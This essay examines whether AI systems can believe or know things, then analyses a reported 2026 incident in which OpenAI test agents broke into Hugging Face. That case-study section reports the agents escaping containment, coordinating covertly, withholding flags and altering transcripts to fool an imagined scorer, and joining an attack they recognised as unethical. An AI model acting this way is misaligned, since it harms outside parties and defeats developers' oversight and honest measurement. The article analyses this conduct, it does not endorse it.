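In 1963, the philosopher Peter Strawson criticised Rudolf Carnap's method of replacing everyday concepts with more exact ones. His objection, as Sundell (2020) puts it in *Changing the Subject*, was that responding to a question about one thing with an answer about another changes the subject. Suppose the customer who ordered the kettle asks whether the shop's AI agent believed it was in stock. The auditor says yes, and explains that by "believed" she means that treating the agent as a believer helps to predict what it does. The customer could fairly reply that this isn't what she asked.

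In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen argues that people can stay on the same topic while the meaning of a word changes. If two people disagree about what a family is, they are both talking about families, even if one uses the word in a revised sense. The topic stays the same partly because of the history that connects the old use to the new one, and partly because of what the people in the conversation treat as the same topic. Cappelen accepts that whether two people are on the same topic therefore depends on interpreters' interests.

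Sundell thinks this works if the objection concerns everyday judgements about whether people are discussing the same thing, but not if it concerns theory. A theorist who knows the word has changed meaning can see that both speakers might be right, and will want to know why their disagreement is genuine. Cappelen answers that what people say with a sentence differs from its technical meaning, and that the everyday kind of disagreement is the kind people care about, sometimes enough to go to war.

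Other philosophers, including Haslanger for some social concepts, hold that a revised concept is still the same concept if it serves the same purpose. Cappelen objects that people may want to change the purpose itself. *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (2021) rejects both replies but argues that the change of subject objection matters less than it seems to. *What Topic Continuity Problem?* (2022) argues that people can replace a concept outright and still keep the topic, depending on what they replace and what they were discussing. Philosophers have not reached a consensus, and the abstract of *The Old Problem Problem* says Strawson's objection still lacks a fully satisfactory treatment.

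Mamin (2025) observes in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration* that only some projects need an especially strong kind of continuity, which seems right for AI. If the customer wants to know whether to trust the agent's next message, the auditor's predictive sense of "believed" is enough. But if she wants to know whether the agent wronged her as a lying shopkeeper would have, an answer in that sense changes the subject, because a system can be predictable without being to blame.

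### Applying the human concepts strictly

One proposal is to keep the existing concepts of belief and knowledge. An AI system would then believe something only if it had a state that met every condition for human belief, and it would know only things it believed.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) discusses the worry that a model's internal states might represent the world without being beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false. A model trained only to predict text can do well by repeating a popular mistake, so it isn't obvious that falsehood is a defect in the state that produces the mistake. Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes a much more demanding account, on which evidence against a belief makes the believer feel bad, and beliefs grow stronger over time if left alone. Language models would probably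 fail that test. *AI Wellbeing* describes a strict form of interpretationism, which it calls "supplemented interpretationism". On this view, a system that can be interpreted as believing something does believe it only if certain background conditions also hold.

Under a strict enough definition of belief, the shop's agent had no beliefs about the kettle, so it produced a false sentence without lying or making an honest mistake. Adopting that definition would discourage people from trusting the agent as they would trust a person. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are.

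The strict proposal also blocks an argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that they can name the capital of France, so they know what it is, and knowledge is a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* presents this as the easiest way to argue that they have beliefs. In the surveys by Chen and colleagues, people readily said that language models know things but were much less willing to say that they hold beliefs. The first step of the argument may therefore use "know" in a loose sense that doesn't require belief.

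The drawback is that an auditor still has to describe the difference between an agent that stops misstating the stock when the owner corrects the product page and one that keeps misstating it whenever a sale is at risk. If neither has beliefs, the auditor needs another word, and people may object to that word too. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes a speaker who mentions a model's "beliefs". The audience objects, and objects again each time the speaker tries a replacement: "subjective distributions", "risk representations" and finally "states". Jessica explains in the comments that decision theorists conventionally call the probabilities they elicit from an agent a "belief distribution", so the speaker was using a technical term that outsiders took to be a claim about minds.

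There is a similar dispute about whether language models speak. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks they have no beliefs or intentions, but objects to defining language in a way that excludes them. He would ask in what senses and for which purposes they take part in it. An auditor could ask the same about belief without claiming that the agent has a mind like her own.

### Making belief a matter of degree

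Shevlin suggests that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He proposes treating belief as a matter of degree. A state could be more or less belief-like in several respects, such as how well it responds to evidence, how freely the system uses it in reasoning and how much emotion comes with it.

Human beliefs already vary in how strongly people feel about them, how long they last and how much people can explain about them. People hold political convictions for years and with strong feelings, but they form and drop beliefs about where they left their glasses with little feeling. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but they may have no account of who did it or why. Some philosophers place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination.

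Shevlin thinks that the concept of belief can extend to machines because it is fairly "shallow": it depends mostly on what a system does and little on the mechanism. Mental imagery is a deeper concept. People with aphantasia report little or no imagery but can still do well on tasks such as rotating an object in the mind, and we say that they manage without imagery rather than that they have a different kind. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, though further evidence could defeat it, and that we should be more cautious about attributing consciousness.

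In the kettle case, a graded concept would describe how far the agent's state has each feature of belief, instead of classifying it as a belief or not. The state might respond well to evidence, because it changes whenever the inventory tool gives a new reading. It would rate lower on use in reasoning if it affects what the agent orders but not what the agent tells customers. It may have no emotional side and may disappear when the conversation ends. The auditor and the customer could agree on all of this without deciding whether to call the state a belief.

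Safety auditors, users and courts would still disagree if they needed a single answer and gave different weights to the respects in which a state can be belief-like. Suppose one agent's state scores 0.9 for responding to evidence and 0.3 for use in reasoning, while another's scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, the second is more belief-like, by 0.65 to 0.60. If responding to evidence gets 70% of the weight, the first is more belief-like, by 0.72 to 0.59. The purpose of the attribution can therefore still affect the answer by affecting the weights.

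The word "degree" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to how belief-like a state is or to how confident the system is. An agent could be only 2% confident that the kettle is in stock, and that state could still be thoroughly belief-like. A newspaper report that the agent "believed it to a low degree" could mean that the state was barely belief-like or that the agent had little confidence.

Shevlin requires a stable pattern of behaviour across contexts, not a single odd message, for legal labels such as deceit. That would be a sensible rule for auditors, but it is awkward for a customer who has only one message as evidence.

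### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" instead of redefining "belief". A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if it is "behaviorally interpretable as believing ...", as quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025). Chalmers defines quasi-desire in the same way. Interpretationists apply the same definition to belief itself, as a theory of what belief is, whereas Chalmers only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means and takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

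The agent quasi-believes that the shelf is empty if its behaviour is best interpreted as that of someone who thinks the shelf is empty and wants the sale anyway. An auditor can report this, and colleagues can use the report whether they think machines have minds or find the idea absurd.

Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap", meaning that even simple systems can have them. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon objects that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, so the term doesn't distinguish modern systems from earlier ones. He also points out that telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs at once, which he thinks makes them look more like predictions about a context than psychological states. Chalmers holds that a core of consistent behaviour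 is enough for a system to have many quasi-beliefs, even if it lacks them in areas where its behaviour is inconsistent.

The prefix may also lead readers to take "quasi-belief" to mean something less than belief, which isn't part of the definition. A company that told a court its agent "only quasi-knew" the shelf was empty would be using a neutral term as a defence.

People can use the new term without deciding whether a system that can be interpreted as believing something actually believes it. But the definition doesn't specify which interpretation schemes are "appropriate", and the auditor and the customer can disagree about that as easily as they disagreed about belief.

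Smolin and Wilder provide an unusually precise scheme. They asked language models about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who the werewolf is in the game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they requested 16 different outputs, including probabilities, votes and bets. They then looked for one number, *z*, between 0 and 1, that would predict all 16. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

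logit(chance of yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x* ÷ (1 − *x*), and *a* and *b* can differ between decisions. This lets one belief lead to different choices. If *b* is 1 and *a* is 0, the model is more likely than not to say yes once *z* passes 0.5. If *a* is −2.2, it needs about 0.9. The shop's agent might need only 0.5 to say that the kettle is probably in stock but 0.9 to promise delivery tomorrow.

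For highly capable models, a number inferred from some of the outputs could be used to order the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Adding a second number did not detectably improve this. This is good evidence that one quasi-belief per case is enough in these tasks. However, the models had little reason to mislead anyone, even in Werewolf, where they saw the game from the position of a player who was not the werewolf.

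Smolin and Wilder tie the scale of *z* to the probabilities that a model states, and this choice could still matter in the kettle case. Suppose the agent always claims to be 98% sure that the kettle is in stock, but orders more kettles whenever the tool returns zero. An interpreter who trusts the stated probabilities would put *z* near 0.98, while one who ties it to the orders would put it near 0. They might also conclude that no single number describes this agent. With quasi-belief, the interpreters would still disagree, but about which scheme to use. That is an improvement, because each can write down a scheme for the other to test.

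They also have to say what the quasi-belief belongs to. Smolin and Wilder let models begin reasoning, split them into separate copies and compared the copies' beliefs. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the models reasoned, so a belief measured in a fresh copy may differ from the one the model held when it wrote a particular message. Chalmers thinks we talk to a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. On that view, the thread that wrote to the customer might have quasi-believed that the kettle was in stock while the thread that answered the warehouse manager did not.

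### A defined term for each setting

The remaining proposal is to replace the single word "belief" with separate terms for auditors, users and courts, each with its own test. The table gives a hypothetical set of terms.

| Setting | Term | Test | The kettle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Guiding state | Editing the state changes what the agent does | The record of zero stock is a guiding state if editing it changes the agent's orders or messages |
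| Everyday use | Stable answer | The agent gives the same answer however the customer asks, and acts on it | "In stock" is a stable answer if the agent repeats it and treats the kettle as available |
| Court | Notice | The company's own records or messages contain the information | The shop had notice, because its inventory tool returned zero |

All three verdicts could be true at once, and nobody would think they conflicted. The auditor's term is close to what Curry calls a cognitive state of belief. The court's term doesn't depend on any view of the agent's mind, and judges already do something similar when they treat a company's records as its own information.

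Separate terms help because a word with several senses can make a bad argument look sound:

1. The agent knew that the shelf was empty.
2. A shop that makes a statement it knows to be false, in order to get a sale, commits fraud.
3. So the shop committed fraud.

The auditor may have established the first line only in the sense that a record of zero stock guided the agent's orders, while the second line is about what the shop knew. A rule of imputation might connect them, but someone would have to argue that it applied. Hardly anyone would think the conclusion followed if the first line read "the agent had a guiding state for zero stock". Behavioural definitions of deception avoid the same confusion by leaving out any claim about intent.

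One objection to using separate terms is that people need to share findings across groups. A court may rely on an auditor's report, and a customer may read about it in the news. Three terms would need three translations, one for each pair, and five would need ten. Haslanger stresses that people depend on shared concepts to communicate and coordinate, but she doesn't think that sharing a concept requires equal expertise. A vet can answer much more detailed questions about dogs than a dog owner can, yet both have the same concept because they use it to pick out the same animals.

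This comparison is a reason for auditors and users to use the same word. Given the same evidence, they should mostly agree about which systems believe what, though the auditor will know far more about how those beliefs work. The comparison doesn't extend to courts, because the vet and the owner never disagree about which animals are dogs in the way that legal notice and belief can differ. For example, a shop can have notice that a shelf is empty while its agent, relying on an outdated product page, believes it is stocked.

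Developers might also exploit a choice of terms. Suppose a deceptive agent has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests, and the results are independent. If the developer has to name one test in advance, the agent passes 20% of the time. If the developer can choose afterwards, at least one test will clear the agent

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of the time. Real tests probably overlap, which would make the advantage smaller. But a single vague word wouldn't prevent this either. A shop could advertise that its assistant "knows our stock" and then tell a court that software knows nothing. It would help more if somebody other than the developer chose the definition and published it before the testing began.

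### Who could set the definition, and how it would spread

Cappelen doubts that anyone can deliberately change what an ordinary word means, because its meaning depends partly on its history, which nobody can alter, and on billions of uses over long periods. Nobody knows how these combine to fix the meaning. If he is right, no laboratory or government will decide what "believes" means in English. Haslanger is more hopeful, but she also treats Cappelen's worry as a serious challenge.

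Fixing the meaning of a word within a document is much easier. Legislatures do this constantly, and courts have to apply those definitions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, for example, calls some programs "electronic agents", although they aren't agents under the law of agency. The term took hold because almost every US state adopted the Act. A legislature also has a good claim to choose legal definitions, since voters can replace its members and the parties to a case can argue about what the words cover. However, "agent" now has two legal senses, which lawyers have to keep apart.

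A laboratory can set definitions only for its own work. Anthropic's system card for its own model counted the unpaid $3.50 refund as lying, but nobody else has to use the word that way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind paper, offers its predictive definition of belief only as a helpful one. Definitions like these spread when other people reuse the tests built on them. If large customers began to demand AgentDecept scores before buying an agent, AgentDecept's definition of deception would become standard in that market, whether or not it was the best. A standards body could publish a shared glossary, and contracts or statutes could then require companies to use it.

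Any of these definitions binds only the people who use the document. Everyone else will give a familiar word its usual meaning, which is a reason to choose unfamiliar words for technical findings. A customer who sees "belief" in an audit report will assume she knows what it means, whereas she would have to look up "guiding state".

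## One security incident judged by an auditor, the public and the courts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By October, safety researchers had studied what the agents were trying to do, the press had argued about whether they had gone rogue, and a nonprofit had sued OpenAI. They all used much the same records, so the case is a good test of how much people with different purposes really disagree about what a system knew and wanted.

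### The break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data the software protects. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but it ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most they could do.

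About 1,200 agents then found a way to leave messages for one another and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which was carried out for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which reached the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

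Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets, which seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. The agents also downloaded four of the company's private code repositories.

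### Whether the agents wanted the answers

According to OpenAI, the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online, and early reports gave the same motive. Wijk and colleagues judge instead that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

Their best evidence is that the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of making contact. The agents didn't submit the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the transcript of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting their flags.

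Attributing this one false belief to the agents explains a lot of odd behaviour that would make little sense if all their beliefs were true. Agents that had a flag held it back. Some warned new arrivals not to look at the flag for their own task, in case it turned up in their transcripts. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. The belief doesn't fit everything they did, though, because they seemed unconcerned about their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read.

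The rest of the evidence is weaker. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 were tagged as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. At least 86 therefore had both tags, so the tags can't show which motive mattered more. An agent might also have wanted records of other runs to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the tags carefully.

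They relied on AI systems because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days on OpenAI's premises. The systems were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The first summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too alarming, partly because the other agents had approved it. Charity towards the system probably made the agents look better than they were, although it is supposed to help an interpreter.

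To separate the two motives, researchers could give some agents the scorer's code and others a set of worked solutions, then see which group lost interest in breaking in. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. On the present evidence, their account looks better than OpenAI's, since agents that already had the flags had little need to steal them. But the two accounts are similar, because on both the agents wanted a passing score they hadn't earned.

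### Who needs to know which motive it was

The difference matters most to a safety auditor. If the agents wanted solutions, OpenAI could lock the solutions away and expect fewer break-ins. If they wanted to get past the scorer, they would still have a reason to attack any system they thought might hold the scorer's code, and perhaps the systems that monitor them. The false belief also matters, because telling the agents how the test was really scored might have prevented the attack. But it would also have ruined the test, since they could then have handed in their flags.

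Some precautions, such as removing impossible tasks from the test, make sense on either account, so an auditor can recommend them without deciding exactly what the agents hoped to find at Hugging Face. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

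She would also want to know whether the agents were deceptive, which depends on the definition used. Agents that prepared fake evidence for the scorer were at least working towards strategic deception, even though the scorer they had in mind didn't exist. Their altered transcripts don't really count as behavioural deception, because the alterations Wijk and colleagues found, in about 7% of the transcripts, were all small, obvious trials that would hardly have misled anyone.

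The investigation did not cover whether the same agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should answer both questions, among others. An auditor deciding whether to trust the next model would probably learn more from those answers than from a final verdict on the motive.

A Hugging Face customer has less reason to care whether the agents wanted the answers or the scorer, because they weren't interested in her data for its own sake in either case. That is only mildly reassuring, because 66 of the 100 agents were tagged as wanting infrastructure or credentials more generally. For a court, the agents entered the company's systems without permission whether they were looking for the answers or the scorer.

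### Rogue AI or human error

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. But Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and had joined in anyway. The article had relied partly on OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent and on a Hugging Face employee's remark that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both could be true of agents that knew what they were doing, just as a student who knowingly breaks into a school to read an exam paper may have no wish to damage anything.

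The press also disagreed about whom to blame. A legal article on Mondaq (2026) contrasts commentators who stressed the agents' unprecedented autonomy with others who called the event "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. The case for human error grew stronger in August, when OpenAI published a list of earlier events:

- By 26 May, agents in training had used messages left on an internal system to help them reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at around that time.
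- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the same internal system. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found signs of an intruder with administrator-level control of that system and took it offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests with some fixes in place.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed these signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

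"Rogue AI" and "human error" each describe part of what happened. The agents used means that OpenAI had forbidden, and OpenAI restarted the tests after several warnings. Calling the agents "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they had plans of their own, because nearly everything they did seems to have been aimed at a better score on the test OpenAI gave them. "Human error" is also misleading if it implies that tighter security would be enough. OpenAI found that the main model increasingly cheated and probed its surroundings during training, which would be a problem even in a secure test environment.

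People who use OpenAI's products mostly need to know whether those products would also break into other systems. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to do this during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in the company's products. This evidence is useful, but it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments on a single test.

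Schneier, who writes about computer security, says there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. If he is right, many people would have attributed hostile aims to agents that had written the same messages. The developer's nationality might be a reason to investigate whether a government was involved, but it isn't evidence about what the agents wanted. A public that changed its verdict because of nationality alone would be making a mistake, not applying its own standard.

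### Why hacking law fits poorly

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The agents may come close to having this intent and knowledge, but they can't be defendants. Although OpenAI can be, nobody there told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he wouldn't use the current Act to bring a charge.

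The article on Mondaq suggests a way round this. One part of the Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Testing a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off might be reckless, but in that provision recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The article's two precedents also involved intentional access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had damaged computers across a network, but he had written it to get into other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker's software update had caused damage the company didn't intend, but Porsche meant the update to reach its customers' cars. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried, however badly, to contain its agents.

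Ryan Calo, a law professor, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he defines as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. That is closer to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge, so the bar for recklessness may be lower than he suggests.

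The next company may find it harder to plead ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first developer could say it didn't know its agents might do this. Some invented numbers show what is right about his argument. Suppose one large test in a hundred leads to a break-in somewhere. A developer that runs 300 such tests can expect at least one break-in with a probability of

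1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

It would then believe with near certainty that some test would go wrong, but have no particular reason to suspect any one of them. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that this amounts to knowing about the break-in described in the indictment.

In June 2026, before the attack, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order didn't change what the Act requires prosecutors to prove. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, published in mid-October, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. Bailey is less sure that amending the Act would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

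### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

At a Senate hearing in the autumn, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment" that included a confession.

He is right about the agents' conduct. A report that 700 employees had recognised that an attack was unethical, joined it and discussed how to falsify their records would be devastating. But replacing agents with employees also changes the legal position, because prosecutors can charge an employee and courts can often impute her intent to the company, while no such rule clearly applies to software. If 700 employees each decided to break the law, we could infer a lot about the company's culture, but the 700 agents were copies of two models, so their decisions are much less independent.

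OpenAI might not be guilty even if its employees had done this, because they would need to have acted partly for its benefit. They would have been cheating on their employer's own test, and OpenAI gains nothing from a false score when it wants to know what its models can do. Ohm's experiment is therefore a good argument that the law treats similar conduct very differently depending on who or what carries it out, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI committed a crime.

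In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil makes a similar comparison for civil claims. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, he argues, OpenAI would have to pay for the harm however carefully it had hired and trained her. In his example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil thinks the agents resemble the first bouncer because they were pursuing a top score, the goal OpenAI had set them.

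That depends on how one describes the goal. The agents pursued a high score, but OpenAI wanted an honest measurement, which the agents were trying to prevent. Employers are often liable for dishonest ways of doing a job, so Weil may well be right. Still, under his comparison, the agents' aims matter more than whether they went after the answers or the scorer. If an agent broke into a company for a purpose unrelated to its task, the developer could argue that the agent was more like the jealous bouncer.

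### Liability without fault

Current law doesn't treat AI systems as employees, so Weil proposes strict liability for developers of the most capable systems. They would have to pay for the harm their systems cause however careful they were, as people who keep wild animals or blast with explosives already do. A victim wouldn't have to prove what reasonable care would have been, which is hard when the developer has most of the evidence. The court also wouldn't have to decide what the AI system intended, just as it doesn't for a wild animal.

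Weil wrote in July that OpenAI's precautions weren't obviously careless, but that part of his case is now weaker. The warnings that OpenAI disclosed in August, and the advice not to stop the run in June, give a plaintiff something definite to criticise. A negligence claim by Hugging Face would now look considerably stronger, although its chief executive said on 31 July that it wouldn't take legal action for now. Strict liability is more useful when a developer has had no warnings, or when nobody outside the company can find them.

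Liability can't deter everything, because a developer won't pay damages beyond what it owns. Weil would therefore also require insurance and let courts award punitive damages for risks too large to insure.

Bills in Rhode Island and New York would partly implement his proposal. As he describes them, they would make a developer liable, however careful it was, when its system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, provided no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent. The bills concern compensation, not the crime of hacking. Courts would still sometimes have to determine what a system believed, for example to decide whether the shop agent's message about the kettle would have been fraud in a human.

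### The California suit

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that the company broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else's computer to be accessed. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

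The agents didn't attack LASST, so it first has to show that it has a right to sue. It relies on the state's unfair competition law and claims it was injured because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told POLITICO he acted because Hugging Face wasn't going to and somebody should. A judge could decide that LASST has no right to sue and dismiss the case without considering what the agents or OpenAI knew.

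LASST also relies on a California statute in force since January 2026. Under the statute, a company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Zaharoff (2026) lists the statute among more than 30 recent California laws on AI and expects courts to determine how far these laws reach.

The statute removes one defence, but it doesn't obviously prove the knowledge that the computer crime law requires. Similarly, a rule that stopped drivers from arguing that their brakes failed by themselves wouldn't prove that a driver knew the brakes were bad. LASST still has to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. When the company resumed the tests on 7 July, it knew that something had gone badly wrong on its own systems, but that isn't the same as knowing that its agents would enter somebody else's. OpenAI now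 reports that agents in training used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, and it would help LASST if anyone at the company had known this by 7 July.

LASST wants court orders, not damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, whether directly or through its agents. If LASST won that order and another group of agents escaped, the parties could again argue about whether OpenAI had known.

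### From the audit report to the courtroom

LASST's complaint takes much of its evidence from the OpenAI and METR reports. It cites Wijk and colleagues' finding that agents recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Wijk and colleagues wanted to help people understand how the agents behaved, but the complaint presents their finding alongside a claim that OpenAI *knowingly* accessed Hugging Face's systems.

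An auditor and a judge could both use the records of the June alert, the messages between agents and the date the tests resumed. A court would want to know how OpenAI selected and preserved these records, because Wijk and colleagues worked from data that OpenAI gave them and most of the transcripts had small gaps.

Evidence about a model's tendencies needs more care when applied to other settings. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. That is strong evidence of what this model does when it has a hard or impossible task, plenty of time and other agents to talk to. It is weaker evidence of what a shop's sales agent would do with ordinary safeguards. A court deciding what a developer should have expected would need to compare the conditions of the test with those of the later accident.

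A court can also use warnings as evidence of what a company foresaw, but only from the day the company received them. The METR report came out on 26 August, so it can't show what OpenAI foresaw on 7 July, though the alert of 27 June might. For any break-in after August, the report is itself a warning, both to OpenAI and to other developers. Another developer that gave persistent agents impossible tasks and left them a way to communicate would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. The report could therefore be stronger evidence against that developer than against OpenAI, even though it doesn't mention that developer.

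Wijk and colleagues write that agents realised the attack was unethical, based on what the agents wrote while reasoning, much of it selected by other AI systems. That evidence may be enough to predict how such agents will respond to a rule, but it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. To treat the agents' knowledge as the company's, a court would need a rule of imputation that covers software. Without such a rule, LASST would do better to prove what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June than what the agents understood in July.

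Safety researchers should be equally cautious about drawing conclusions about the model from the court's decision. If the court ruled that OpenAI had knowingly caused the access, they would learn something about the company's legal responsibility but nothing new about the model. If it dismissed the suit because LASST had no right to bring it, the dismissal would not show that the agents were innocent.

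Companies have reason to dislike the use of audits in lawsuits. The article on Mondaq advises them to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, because a documented risk assessment can help rebut a charge of recklessness, but the same document can show that they knew of the risk. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting the report, though they stand by its conclusions. A court that relies on this report should bear in mind that OpenAI chose to let the investigators in, set the limits of their inquiry and could remove non-public information before publication.
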